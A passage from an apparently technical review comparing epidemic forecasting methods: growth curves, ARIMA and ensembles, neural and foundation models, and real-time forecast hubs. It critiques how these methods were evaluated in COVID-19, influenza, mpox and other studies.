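They also argue that their curves did better than a compartmental model from the South African COVID-19 Modelling Consortium. On 12 June the consortium forecast 278,000 cases for 6 July, which was 35% too high. But that forecast was for 24 days ahead, and the Richards curve's forecast for 25 days ahead was 38% too low. The actual count fell within the consortium's range of 132,000 to 535,000.

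For deaths, the Gompertz curve did converge, and its forecasts were within 7% of the reported total on all six dates. Its long tail helped: on 22 July it forecast 5,707 deaths against 5,940 reported, while the logistic curve was 36% too low and the Richards curve 61% too low. For deaths in the Western Cape, however, the Gompertz forecast was 10% too high by the same date.

### Gompertz forecasts for European countries

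In the spring of 2020, Català and colleagues tested the Gompertz curve on every country with more than 1,000 cases. For each past day, they fitted the curve to the 15 cumulative counts up to that day and forecast the next five days. The average error was about 2% one day ahead and 5% five days ahead. The forecast ranges, meant to contain 99% of outcomes, contained about 90% on the first day and 60% on the fifth. Giving the last three counts a hundred times the weight of the others reduced the errors a little, mainly near the peak.

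The same paper prints forecasts made on 29 April for the ten countries with the most cases in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland. By 4 May, the forecast totals were off by 0.9% on average. A forecast of no new cases at all would have been off by only 5.0%. Measured on the new cases of those five days, the Gompertz curve's average error was 17%. For Switzerland it forecast 373 new cases and there were 641, an error of 42%, yet its error on the Swiss total was also 0.9%. (The 5% in the larger test includes weeks when totals were growing much faster, so the two figures are not comparable.)

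A later paper from the same group, *Country-report pattern corrections of new cases*, uses the harder measure, scoring forecasts of new cases over the following one, two and three weeks. It covers 23 European countries, with two forecasts a week from September to November 2020. Before fitting, the team removed each country's weekday pattern. For example, if Monday counts average 80% of the seven-day mean, a Monday count of 4,000 becomes 5,000. The best version fitted both the new cases and the running total over the last 14 days. Its typical error was about 20% at one week and 25% to 40% at two to three weeks.

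The team also looked for a warning sign of a bad forecast that would be visible before the outcome was known. They refitted the curve with slightly more or fewer days of data and called a forecast unstable if it changed a lot. One forecast for Slovenia changed by more than 40% when the fit used 15 days instead of 14. About a fifth of the 480 forecasts were unstable, and dropping them removed many of the largest errors. The table gives the share of forecasts that were off by more than 50%.

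| Horizon | 2020, all forecasts | 2020, stable forecasts | 2021, stable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 4–5% | 2% | 1–2% |
| Two weeks | about 15% | 11% | 3% |
| Three weeks | about 30% | slightly lower | 10% |

The check on 2021 data is valuable because the team had settled the method using 2020 data. The results are still somewhat better than a health agency could have expected at the time, because the weekday corrections came from the same three months as the forecasts, so early forecasts benefited from later data, and because the team left out countries with large gaps or few cases. A filter that withholds a fifth of the forecasts also leaves the agency without a forecast on those dates, which may be when it most needs one.

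The four-way comparison has no persistence baseline, meaning a forecast that repeats last week's total. If new cases are growing by 3% a day, such a forecast is 19% too low, about the same as the Gompertz curve's typical one-week error. Whether the curve beat persistence therefore depends on how fast cases were changing.

### Why five days is an easy horizon

Suppose an outbreak has 10,000 cases and the total is growing by 15% a day. Two Gompertz curves match both figures, but in one the growth rate decays at b = 0.05 per day and in the other at b = 0.07.

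| Days ahead | Total with b = 0.05 | Total with b = 0.07 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19,400 | 18,800 | 3% |
| 10 | 32,600 | 29,400 | 10% |
| 30 | 102,800 | 65,600 | 36% |
| Final size | 200,900 | 85,200 | 58% |

Five days ahead, the two curves give such similar forecasts that either would look accurate even if the other were correct. A month ahead, the choice of curve changes the forecast by more than a third.

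Persistence, which repeats today's count, is also more accurate over short horizons. If new cases grow by 3% a day, its forecast is 14% too low after five days, 26% after ten and 59% after thirty. The advantage of a short horizon is even larger for running totals. South Africa's total on 22 June was 82% of its total on 26 June, but only 27% of its total on 22 July.

Models can beat a flat forecast within two weeks, though. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* ranks models on 324 simulated epidemics at horizons of 1 to 14 days. Its flat baseline, the average of the past seven days, did poorly overall and came first in only a small fraction of the epidemics.

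### A forecast below the current total

Mangla, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Short-term forecasting of the COVID-19 outbreak in India*, fitted three curves to India's cumulative cases from 30 January to 20 December 2020. They judged the Gompertz curve the best fit based on its R² of 0.988, compared with 0.974 for the logistic curve and 0.934 for plain exponential growth.

For 4 January 2021, the logistic curve predicted 5.09 million cumulative cases in India (95% range 5.06 to 5.11 million), and the Gompertz curve predicted 6.58 million. Both forecasts were impossible because India had already reported about 10 million cases when the data ended, about 4.9 million more than the logistic forecast and 3.4 million more than the Gompertz. A forecast of no further cases would have been far more accurate than either curve.

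The R² of 0.988 for a curve that ends 3.5 million cases below the data seems to have been calculated on a logarithmic scale. On the fitted data, the RMSE was 0.92 million cases for the exponential curve, 1.35 million for the Gompertz and 1.94 million for the logistic. A curve with a higher RMSE on the same data must have a lower R², so the paper's figures probably mix two scales. Mangla and colleagues say that they took logarithms for the logistic, and the R² values of both S-shaped curves seem to be on that scale. If the exponential's R² is on the ordinary scale, the R² values on that scale would be about 0.86 for the Gompertz and 0.70 for the logistic.

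A logarithmic scale makes the error look small. India's total rose from 1 case to 10 million, which is 16 units on a natural logarithmic scale, and the difference between 6.5 and 10 million is only 0.43 units. Logarithms also affect the fit. Least squares on logarithms gives a 35% error at 100 cases the same weight as a 35% error at 10 million, so the early weeks, with very few cases, can pull the end of the curve far from the latest count.

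Shifting the curves up to start at 10 million would correct their level but not their slope. The Gompertz curve rose by only about 5,000 cases a day over the two weeks. Mangla and colleagues also fitted an ARIMA model, which they preferred. It started at 10.13 million and rose by about 19,000 a day.

### Good fits and poor forecasts

In the Indian case, checking the last data point would have revealed the mistake. In South Africa, the curves appeared to fit well, but ranking them by fit gave the wrong order for forecasting. The AIC, which penalizes extra parameters (lower is better), was 555 for the Richards curve, 557 for the three-parameter logistic and 559 for the four-parameter one. The usual formula converts these values into a weight of 0.67 for the Richards curve. An average using these weights would have forecast about 243,000 cases for 22 July, compared with 309,000 from the logistic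 alone and 381,798 reported. The Richards curve also had the best AIC for deaths but forecast them worst.

The forecast depends on how a curve bends after the last count, and past counts may contain little information about that. The two invented Gompertz curves above are at most 300 cases apart on any past date, but their final sizes differ by more than 115,000.

Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025) prove in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* that perfect, noise-free data on new cases would uniquely determine the parameters of the Gompertz, Richards and generalized logistic curves. This property is called structural identifiability. Practical identifiability is whether real, noisy data can determine the parameters uniquely, and they use simulated data to show how noise reduces the accuracy of the estimates.

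Their equation for the Gompertz curve shows where the difficulty comes from. If y is the number of new cases a day, and y′ and y″ are its slope and curvature, then

y″y = y′² − b y y′ − b² y²

With perfect data, a forecaster would know y, y′ and y″ exactly and could solve for b. If g is the daily growth rate of new cases, y′/y, then under the equation g falls by b(g + b) a day. In the invented outbreak, g is 10% and falling by 0.75 percentage points a day if b = 0.05, or 8% and falling by 1.05 points a day if b = 0.07. Daily counts that vary by 10% or 20% through reporting alone can easily hide that difference for a week or more.

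In-sample errors for two models can also measure different tasks. Diaz Perez, Chinarro and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Growth Patterns of COVID-19 Cases*, fitted Gompertz and ARIMA models to cumulative cases in Austria, Switzerland and Israel up to 19 May 2020. For Israel, the Gompertz curve had an R² of 0.9993 and a MAPE of 17.6%, and ARIMA had 0.9998 and 4.9%. ARIMA's fitted values are normally one-day forecasts from the true previous counts, so they should be closer to the data than a single curve fitted to three months of cases.

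Diaz Perez and colleagues did not test either model on held-back data. Their forecast final totals were only 1% to 3% above the totals at the time. They expected the pandemic to end in the three countries in June or July 2020 if control measures continued and there were no uncontrolled outbreaks. All three countries had much larger waves later that year.

*Insights on United States cumulative measles cases during the 2026 outbreak* compares an ARIMA-type model with three regressions for count data. The regressions all fit the running total very well and produced almost identical curves, so in-sample error was not useful for choosing among them.

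### A power-law logistic curve

Triambak, Mahapatra and colleagues (2021), in *A new logistic growth model applied to COVID-19 fatality data*, designed a curve for epidemics that grow as a power of time instead of exponentially, as they may under strict control measures. With N for cumulative deaths,

dN/dt = λt^α [1 − (t/β)^γ]^(β/ε)

The first factor produces the rise, and the bracketed factor stops it. An earlier version had five free parameters, and very different values fitted the data almost equally well, again a problem of practical identifiability. The team therefore replaced the outer exponent with β/ε and fixed β at 500 days, leaving four free parameters.

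The curves were fitted to five-day averages of daily deaths from the rising part of the first wave in four countries, then extended over the rest of the wave. The table gives the RMSE in deaths per day and the coverage of the 95% ranges.

| Country | Logistic | Richards | Generalized Richards | Power-law logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 51.7 (17%) | 17.4 (76%) | 31.8 (21%) | 18.8 (60%) |
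| China | 28.8 (40%) | 22.7 (32%) | 109.3 (31%) | 11.4 (58%) |
| Denmark | 3.9 (61%) | 2.6 (73%) | 24.2 (15%) | 2.0 (88%) |
| Germany | 57.1 (26%) | 22.6 (59%) | 90.1 (25%) | 25.1 (47%) |

The new curve had the lowest error in China and Denmark, and the Richards curve had the lowest in Belgium and Germany. The generalized Richards curve, which adds a parameter for slow early growth, was the worst in three of the four countries. Only the power-law curve in Denmark came close to 95% coverage, at 88%.

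Triambak and colleagues call these errors out-of-sample, but their formula averages over every day of the curve, including the days used for fitting. They also developed the parameter limits by comparing fits with data from the same four countries. The results therefore probably overstate the new curve's accuracy. Even so, its forecasts depended heavily on the last few days of data. For Germany, the RMSE was 24.8 with 31 days of data and 50.1 with 27. For China, it was 10.0 with 28 days and 31.7 with 22.

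### ARIMA, exponential smoothing and sub-epidemic ensembles

Simple statistical models are a fairer test of growth curves than persistence alone, because they can follow a trend and, like the curves, need only case counts. Exponential smoothing averages past counts with weights that shrink by a constant factor for each step back. Its simplest version gives a flat forecast, like persistence with some of the noise removed, and Holt's version adds a trend. ARIMA can produce either kind of forecast, and with one round of differencing and no other terms it is the same as persistence.

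Bleichrodt and colleagues compared sub-epidemic models with ARIMA, a straight line, Prophet (a trend-and-season model from Facebook) and a generalized additive model, which fits a smooth curve through time. Sub-epidemic models add several growth curves together. The team made weekly forecasts of mpox cases one to four weeks ahead from July 2022 to early 2023, for seven countries and the world. An ensemble or single model from the sub-epidemic family did best in Brazil, Canada, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the world. In Canada, its mean absolute error was 59% to 68% lower than ARIMA's.

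ARIMA performed best in France, where cases had two peaks with nearly straight stretches between them. For the United States, the best model depended on the data source. With counts from the website Our World in Data, a sub-epidemic ensemble had an MAE 51% to 61% below ARIMA's, but with counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the GAM performed best. Since the best model can change with the data source even for the same epidemic, a small lead in one country is weak evidence for which model to use next time.

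Bleichrodt and colleagues also found that the statistical models did best most often while cases were rising, and the sub-epidemic ensembles did best most often afterwards. Worldwide, cases had been falling since about September, so most forecast dates came during the decline. Models built from curves that level off have an advantage in that period, and much of the data in the overall averages comes from it. During the rise, when hospitals have the most to gain from a forecast, the evidence favours the simpler models, though it comes from few forecast dates.

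A year later, in *StatModPredict*, the same group (Bleichrodt, Phan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of model on yearly HIV diagnoses in the US Midwest. They used ten years of data up to 2017 to forecast the next four years. The table shows the mean absolute error in diagnoses per year and the coverage of the 95% ranges.

| Model | MAE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-epidemic, weighted ensemble | 241 | 75% |
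| Generalized linear model | 260 | 50% |
| Sub-epidemic, unweighted ensemble | 295 | 75% |
| GAM | 303 | 50% |
| Prophet | 358 | 0% |
| ARIMA | 438 | 50% |

The weighted ensemble beat the generalized linear model, a regression on time, by 7%. This is a very small test, with one forecast origin and four outcomes, so coverage of 75% means three outcomes out of four. The contrast with the in-sample results is more informative. Averaged over three forecast dates, ARIMA had the best AIC of the three models that had one, yet it had the highest forecast error in the table. AIC for a differenced ARIMA model is not strictly comparable with the others. Prophet's ranges contained 93% of the data used for fitting but none of the four later outcomes.

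*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) pools Gompertz, Richards and generalized logistic curves with ARIMA, exponential smoothing, Holt's method, exponential growth, a random walk with drift and two compartmental models. The tests cover three US waves in 2020 and 2021. One set of forecasts used only the last 10 days of data to predict 5 and 10 days ahead, and the other used 30 to 80 days of data to predict 10 and 30 days ahead.

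The team combined all ten models into ensembles and kept adjusting the weights to favor models with low recent errors. Three of these adaptive ensembles had the lowest average WIS. They improved the ranges more clearly than the central forecasts, and a plain average of the ten models remained competitive in several settings. On average, the 95% ranges still contained fewer than 95% of the observed counts. All the forecasts used the final version of the data. In a real outbreak, recent counts would be incomplete, so weights based on the latest errors would probably work less well.

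## Benchmarks across many outbreaks

A model can win a comparison on a single epidemic by luck. Benchmarks reduce this risk by running the same models on many series under the same rules. Three benchmarks of epidemic forecasts came out in 2026, and in all three, models that had learned from many series mostly beat models fitted to a single series. None of the three includes a growth curve, so they are mainly useful for choosing among learned models.

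### The M competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised a series of competitions since 1982, mostly on business and economic data. In the third, M3, whose results came out in 2000, an automated neural network trained on one short series at a time did worse than simple methods such as exponential smoothing.

The 2018 M4 competition compared 61 forecasting methods on 100,000 time series. None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat a plain average of three exponential smoothing forecasts, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted persistence forecast. The winner combined exponential smoothing, fitted to each series separately, with an LSTM that shared weights across many series. The runner-up, FFORMA, used boosted trees trained on a large collection of other series to weight nine standard forecasts for each series.

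The M5 competition in 2020 covered 42,840 series of sales at Walmart stores. Most of the leading entries used gradient boosting trained on many products and stores at once.

Learned models therefore began to win once they were trained on pooled data. Pooling may help less with epidemics, because neighbouring regions often have their waves at the same time.

### Forty data sets and fifteen models

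Panja and colleagues ran 15 models on 40 public data sets: 21 on COVID-19, nine on dengue, two each on influenza, chikungunya, Zika and tuberculosis, and one each on measles and chickenpox. Each data set contains 4 to 107 regional series, with 60 to 2,088 time steps. The models forecast 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead for weekly data, and 6, 12 and 24 months ahead for monthly data.

The table gives average ranks at the shortest horizon, on a scale from 1 (best) to 15 (worst). The symmetric percentage error (SMAPE) divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the true count, so it cannot exceed 200%. KAN, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, learns a curve for each connection instead of the single weight an ordinary neural network learns. N-BEATS is a stack of networks, each correcting the errors of the one before.

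| Model | Rank by MASE | Rank by RMSE | Rank by SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| TimesFM | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| KAN | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Random forest | 6.0 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| XGBoost | 6.3 | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| LSTM | 9.4 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| Persistence | 10.3 | 12.0 | 10.1 |
| N-BEATS | 11.8 | 8.8 | 10.6 |

The two foundation models also led at the longer horizons. By MASE, Chronos-2 had the best average rank at the medium horizon, and TimesFM had the best average rank, 2.21, at the longest.

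Panja and colleagues used a Friedman test to check whether the models' average ranks differed by more than chance would produce. The p-value was below 0.01 for every horizon and error measure. A follow-up test found no significant difference between the two foundation models, while most of the others ranked significantly lower. With 15 models and 40 data sets, the usual formula requires a gap of about 3.4 between two average ranks for significance. By MASE, all the other models in the table trail Chronos-2 by more than that. By RMSE, KAN is within the margin, and by SMAPE so are the random forest and XGBoost. Because the 21 COVID-19 data sets record the same pandemic, there are fewer than 40 independent tests and the true margin is probably wider.

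Panja and colleagues describe the tree models as competitive at short horizons. The errors were sometimes very similar, as for COVID-19 in Belgium, where the random forest had a MASE of 0.029 and Chronos-2 had 0.025. But a tree model beat both foundation models on short-horizon MASE in only two data sets, COVID-19 in Japan and dengue in Brazil.

#### Diseases, short series and zeros

According to Panja and colleagues, foundation models do best on diseases that spread through air and droplets, while simpler models do better on the sudden outbreaks of mosquito-borne diseases. Their tables support this only in part. At the short horizon, a foundation model had the lowest MASE in 11 of the 13 data sets on dengue, chikungunya and Zika. A foundation model had the lowest RMSE, which gives most weight to the regions with the most cases, in only 7 of those 13, compared with 14 of 21 for COVID-19.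 For chickenpox in Hungary, the best model was TiDE, a neural network that reads the whole window at once, with a MASE of 0.91 against 1.12 for Chronos-2. *Meeting Global Health Needs via Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2025) also found that no single model was best across all diseases, regions and countries.

Seven data sets have fewer than 100 time steps, and a foundation model had the lowest short-horizon MASE in six of them. This fits the idea that pretraining makes up for a short history. The exception is COVID-19 in Chile, with 97 days of data, 71% of them zeros. There, persistence (1.17) and DeepAR, an LSTM-based model (1.13), both had a lower MASE than Chronos-2 (1.31). Zeros reduced accuracy less in longer series. In the COVID-19 data for China, 75% of the values are zero but there are 320 days, and TimesFM scored 0.28 against 0.80 for the best tree model.

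#### Faults in the test

Persistence, which repeats the last count as its forecast, had the highest median error at every horizon, but this baseline seems to contain a mistake. For COVID-19 in the Czech Republic, it missed by an average of 217 cases a day per region, while Chronos-2 missed by 0.7. Its error was also almost the same every day. Persistence could be that far off only if cases had collapsed right after the forecast origin, and then the other models, which had the same history, would have missed too. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence that any model beats persistence.

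The LSTM's middling rank is also doubtful. For tuberculosis in Chinese provinces, which reported about 2,000 cases a month on average, its SMAPE was 199.9%, which means its forecasts were close to zero. Neural networks can fail like this when they receive large counts without rescaling. Panja and colleagues kept nearly all models at the default settings of a software library, with 50 passes through the training data, and they acknowledge that tuning could improve the results. This choice favoured the foundation models, which needed no training.

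The target in at least one data set seems to be the running total of cases. DeepAR's forecasts for India had a SMAPE of 199.98% and an average error of 1.1 million, so the true values must have averaged about 1.1 million per region. India had reported about 34 million cases by the end of that data set, in October 2021, or 1.1 million for each of its 31 regions. So TimesFM's SMAPE of 0.04% on the same data is much less impressive than it looks.

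The published error formulas cover one test window at the end of each series. Several COVID-19 series end in late 2023 or 2024, when few people were still getting tested. In the Czech data, a forecaster only had to predict that counts would stay near zero, and the MASE is only 0.008 because its denominator comes from years that included enormous waves. A rolling-origin test over the whole pandemic would have been much harder. Panja and colleagues also scored only point forecasts, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the models estimate uncertainty.

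#### Could the foundation models have seen the answers?

All 40 data sets are public, and the latest ends in May 2024, before Chronos-2 was released in 2025. A large collection of real series used for pretraining might therefore include some of the test data, or related series that rose and fell with the same waves. TimesFM's training collection included real series, and Panja and colleagues report no check for overlap with their data sets.

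Chronos-2 was trained on synthetic series, which would rule out direct overlap between its training data and the test outbreaks. It did about as well as TimesFM, so the foundation models' lead is probably not mainly due to having seen the test data in training. A cleaner test would use only outbreaks that began after the developers had finished collecting their training data.

### Influenza in ten US regions

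Jafari and colleagues tested 17 neural models and ARIMA on the same data on doctor visits for influenza-like illness. Unlike Panja and colleagues, they gave each model only the version of the data available on the forecast date. The table shows the mean squared error for some of the models.

| Model | Average | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFoundationCore | 0.382 | 0.118 | 0.627 |
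| PatchTST, pretrained on hospital admissions | 0.412 | 0.124 | 0.678 |
| PatchTST, no pretraining | 0.439 | 0.129 | 0.722 |
| LSTM, all four weeks at once | 0.449 | 0.145 | 0.735 |
| Chronos, best version | 0.683 | 0.151 | 1.247 |
| Time-LLM | 0.724 | 0.394 | 1.050 |
| ARIMA | 0.962 | 0.145 | 1.981 |

The best-performing model, MultiFoundationCore, uses a network that learns how to combine the outputs of several pretrained forecasters. Jafari and colleagues developed it, and people usually tune their own model more carefully than its competitors, so the comparison may favor it. Its average error was only 7% lower than that of the best single model, the pretrained PatchTST, which would be a reasonable choice for anyone who wants something simpler.

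The evidence that pretraining helps more at longer horizons is mixed. The larger gains mentioned earlier for forecasts three and four weeks ahead are in absolute error, which is larger at those horizons anyway. In percentage terms, pretraining on hospital admissions lowered PatchTST's error by 4% at one week and by 6% or 7% at each later week. For iTransformer, a related model, the gain was largest at one week (15%) and about 10% at four. In a separate test on the last six months of data, PatchTST's gain was zero at one week and 15% at three and four weeks.

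Models based on language-processing methods did poorly. Time-LLM feeds the numbers through a language model, here GPT-2, whose weights stay fixed. Chronos, the predecessor of Chronos-2, converts each value into one of a fixed set of symbols and predicts the next symbol. Jafari and colleagues suggest that these conversions lose information about the level and slope of the curve. Chronos was competitive one week ahead, but its errors grew quickly as it fed its own forecasts back in. Jafari and colleagues ran it without any further training on influenza, whereas PatchTST and the LSTM were trained on about 20 years of influenza data.

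Differences in the models and data may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Panja and colleagues, where Chronos-2 was among the best models and the LSTM was far behind. Chronos-2 is a newer model, and their benchmark compared it with untuned networks that often had only a year or two of data. Here the LSTM had rescaled inputs and a long history, and it came within 3% of the PatchTST model without pretraining. A forecaster with decades of data on the same disease may gain little from a general-purpose foundation model used without further training.

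Long histories are less common for other targets. With about three years of data on influenza hospital admissions, an LSTM with only a few units had a lower error than the full-size LSTM, PatchTST and iTransformer. Its error was 27% below PatchTST's.

Jafari and colleagues also trained models on some regions and tested them on others. The LSTM's average error over four weeks was 36% higher than in the main test, but PatchTST's was only 2% higher. When they retrained PatchTST every 10 weeks instead of every 200, its average error fell by 4%.

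### Ten thousand separate waves

Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) built *IDOBE*, a benchmark for outbreaks with little history. They split long records, some from as early as 1910, into 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases by smoothing each series and cutting it wherever the smoothed curve turned from falling to rising. They dropped pieces shorter than 8 weeks or longer than 52, and added four weeks of data at each end of the rest.

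The 11 models made forecasts one to four weeks ahead as each outbreak progressed. ARIMA and exponential smoothing were refitted to the outbreak at every step. The nine neural networks were trained on 60% of the outbreaks, tuned on another 20% and tested on the remaining 20%. The table shows two error measures for six of the models. The temporal fusion transformer combines an LSTM with attention, while the plain network has no recurrence or attention.

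| Model | MAPE, week 1 | MAPE, week 4 | Normalised squared error, week 1 | Normalised squared error, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal fusion transformer | 50% | 73% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| N-BEATS | 52% | 82% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Exponential smoothing | 56% | 100% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Plain network | 65% | 68% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| ARIMA | 67% | 166% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| LSTM | 68% | 82% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Exponential smoothing was very accurate one week ahead, but its accuracy fell quickly at longer horizons. The plain network was poor at one week and only slightly worse further ahead. When the WIS was divided by the true count, exponential smoothing scored best before the peak and the temporal fusion transformer scored best after it. Similarly, in the mpox forecasts described earlier, simple statistical models were most often the best while cases were rising.

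As printed, the WIS formula used here multiplies each miss by 2/α instead of the standard 1, so a miss outside a 98% range would count 100 times as much as it should. If the code does the same, the score penalizes narrow ranges far too heavily, which would explain why the scores are several times larger than the percentage errors.

The random split also helps the neural networks. The winter 2021–22 COVID-19 wave could be in the training set for one state and in the test set for a neighbouring state. The networks may therefore have learned the timing and height of a wave they were meant to forecast, while ARIMA and exponential smoothing had data from only one outbreak. A split by date would have prevented this.

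Adiga and colleagues cut the case records into single waves, using the whole record to find where each wave began and ended, but forecasters don't have the whole record during an outbreak. Adiga and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark of single waves leaves out the new waves that follow changes in policy or in the virus. A network trained on single waves can learn that every series rises once and then falls, which is the assumption built into a growth curve.

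### Forecasting from simulated outbreaks

When a disease is new, a forecaster can look for past situations that resemble the present one and see what happened next. Earlier researchers had used this approach, called the method of analogues, to forecast influenza in France. It needs a library of past outbreaks, which Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025) replaced with simulated outbreaks in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*.

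The library consists of outbreaks simulated with a model of susceptible, infected and recovered people, using basic reproduction numbers from about 1.1 to 19. The simulations join several waves at random intervals and include added noise. To make a forecast, the method compares the week-to-week changes in the last five counts with those in every five-week stretch of the library.

For example, if the last five weekly counts are 100, 130, 170, 220 and 280, the changes are +30, +40, +50 and +60. The distance to a stretch in the library is the sum of the absolute differences between its changes and these.

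| Changes in the library stretch | Distance | Change in the following week |
|---|---|---|
| +28, +41, +53, +58 | 8 | +40 |
| +35, +45, +50, +50 | 20 | −10 |
| +25, +38, +55, +70 | 22 | +85 |
| −20, −15, −10, −5 | 230 | 0 |

If the method keeps the three closest stretches, the median of their next changes is +40, so the forecast is 320 cases. The real version keeps the closest 4,422 of 18,387 stretches, almost a quarter of the library. Murph and colleagues chose these numbers by testing on a separate set of simulated outbreaks, so they needed no data on the new disease. The ranges come from a statistical distribution for counts, and their width depends on the method's recent errors.

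Murph and colleagues tested their method on weekly COVID-19 cases in US states from August 2020 to March 2023, using the data as they stood on each forecast date. It had a lower MAE than about 78% of 57 models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, and a lower WIS than about 76% of 54. It also beat at least half of the ten strongest hub models. As they point out, the comparison is not quite fair to the hub teams, because Murph's group developed the method after the pandemic had begun and could check its accuracy on real data as they worked, while the hub teams had to commit to their forecasts in advance.

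Simulated data can also train neural networks. In *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simulated outbreaks, on older records of other respiratory diseases, or on both, and then forecast COVID-19 in US states from June 2020 to December 2022. None of the models trained on COVID-19 data, yet all beat persistence, with relative WIS between 0.63 and 0.77. Training on simulations worked better than training on real outbreaks, and both together worked best.

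The advantage mostly remained when Osthus and colleagues gave each model the same number of examples, so the larger number of simulations does not fully explain it. They then trained a classifier to distinguish simulated series from older real ones, and it labelled more than 90% of the COVID-19 examples as simulated. The simulations apparently resembled COVID-19 more than the older diseases did, but the simulator was developed after the pandemic began, and its designers may have been influenced by what they had seen.

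Four of the eight models also had a lower relative WIS than the hub's ensemble, which scored 0.81 over the shared period. The hub's teams worked with incomplete data, whereas Osthus and colleagues used the final counts and describe their results as a best case. Their two strongest models also required data on which virus variant caused each case, which came too late to use in real time.

FFORMA, the M4 runner-up, also has an epidemic version. In *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting*, Murph, Beesley and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees on simulated outbreaks to choose the weights of nine simple models, including persistence, ARIMA and the method of analogues. Across 11 data sets on ten diseases, the weighted average had an MAE 12% lower and an RMSE 6% lower than an average with equal weights, which is notoriously hard to beat. The trees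 chose nearly equal weights about 40% of the time.

In *Transfer Learning using 66 Diseases for Disease Forecasting Applications*, Beesley, Murph and colleagues (2026) pooled real data from 66 diseases to train machine-learning models.

### The missing growth curves

Neither the nine simple models in that ensemble nor the models in the three benchmarks include a growth curve. Growth curves and neural networks can be compared indirectly through ARIMA. Ensembles of sub-epidemic curves beat ARIMA on mpox in several countries, and neural networks beat it on influenza in the ten-region study. But ARIMA's rank depends heavily on the horizon. It tied with the LSTM that forecast all four weeks at once when predicting one week ahead, but its error was 2.7 times the LSTM's at four weeks. Both results are consistent with a growth curve doing better or worse than the neural networks.

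Adiga and colleagues' collection of single waves would suit a direct test of growth curves, since a logistic or Richards curve could be refitted every week, as ARIMA was. Having only one wave in each series would help both the curves and the neural networks.

At least one earlier contest did include a growth curve. A simple nonlinear growth model did best in a challenge to forecast chikungunya in the Americas in 2014 and 2015, according to *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020). The disease had reached the region only in late 2013, so the teams had very little local history for a more flexible model to learn from.

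## Forecasts submitted in real time

Teams in a forecast hub submit forecasts each week, before the outcome is known, and the organisers score everyone by the same rules. The benchmarks in the previous section were built when the outcomes were already known. For more than a year, a group in Catalonia used a Gompertz curve to forecast COVID-19 cases for a European hub. Its forecasts scored better than the average competitor's but worse than those of the ensemble of all the models. Learned models have a longer record in the US influenza hub, where some of them have done very well, but as a group they have not done consistently better than simpler models.

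### The rules of a hub

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of weekly cases and deaths in 32 countries, with funding from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) covers the year from 8 March 2021 to 7 March 2022. Each week's data were complete on Sunday, and teams then had two days to submit forecasts for the next one to four weeks. Anyone could take part, and teams entered 48 models.

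FluSight, the influenza challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has a tighter timetable. In 2023–24, hospital data up to the previous Saturday came out around noon on Wednesday, and forecasts were due the same day. They covered the current week and the next three, so the longest forecast was for the fourth week after the latest data.

These rules prevent many of the faults in the single-country comparisons. A team can't choose its inputs or settings after seeing the test period, and it can't drop a forecast that turned out badly, because the hub already has it. It also has to work with recent counts that health authorities may still revise. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes a ten-week study that went further, with evaluation criteria announced before it began.

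Hub scores can still slightly overstate forecast accuracy. Sherratt and colleagues excluded forecasts made in the same week as an anomalous count or the week after, and they called a count anomalous if a later release changed it by more than 5%. Unrevised data would have hurt forecasts most in those weeks.

Teams also join late and skip weeks, so a simple average would favor teams that miss the hard weeks. Suppose model A files only in quiet weeks and has an average WIS of 20, while model B files all season and averages 60. A looks three times as good, but B averaged 16 in the quiet weeks, so B was better on average in the weeks when both made forecasts. Hubs therefore compare each pair of models only on the forecasts that both filed, dividing one model's average WIS by the other's. A model's relative WIS is the geometric mean of its ratios to all its competitors, divided by the same figure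 for the baseline, which is persistence with a range around it.

### A Gompertz curve in the European hub

The Catalan group entered the version of its Gompertz model that corrects for each country's weekday pattern. It kept its filter for withholding forecasts that it judged unstable. *Country-report pattern corrections of new cases* compares the model with 28 others from 6 September 2021 to 26 December 2022, which included the first Omicron waves. The Gompertz model had a lower error than the average of the other models at one and two weeks ahead. The hub's ensemble beat every individual model.

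This is a respectable result for a curve that uses only case counts, but the average is easy to beat when some competitors do very badly. If five models have errors of 20%, 22%, 25%, 30% and 200%, their average is 59%, so a model with an error of 50% beats the average even though it is worse than four of the five. Weak forecasts were common in the hub. For cases and deaths together, Sherratt and colleagues found a median relative WIS of 1.04 among the individual models, slightly worse than persistence.

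The filter also probably makes the Gompertz curve look somewhat better than it would if it had to forecast every week. Comparing models only on shared forecasts removes the advantage of skipping weeks that are hard for every model, but not the advantage of skipping weeks that are hard mainly for the Gompertz curve. Its fit becomes unstable when the recent counts don't show clearly where the curve is bending, and the comparison leaves those weeks out even if another model forecast them well. The filter is still sensible for a health agency that would rather have no forecast than a wild one.

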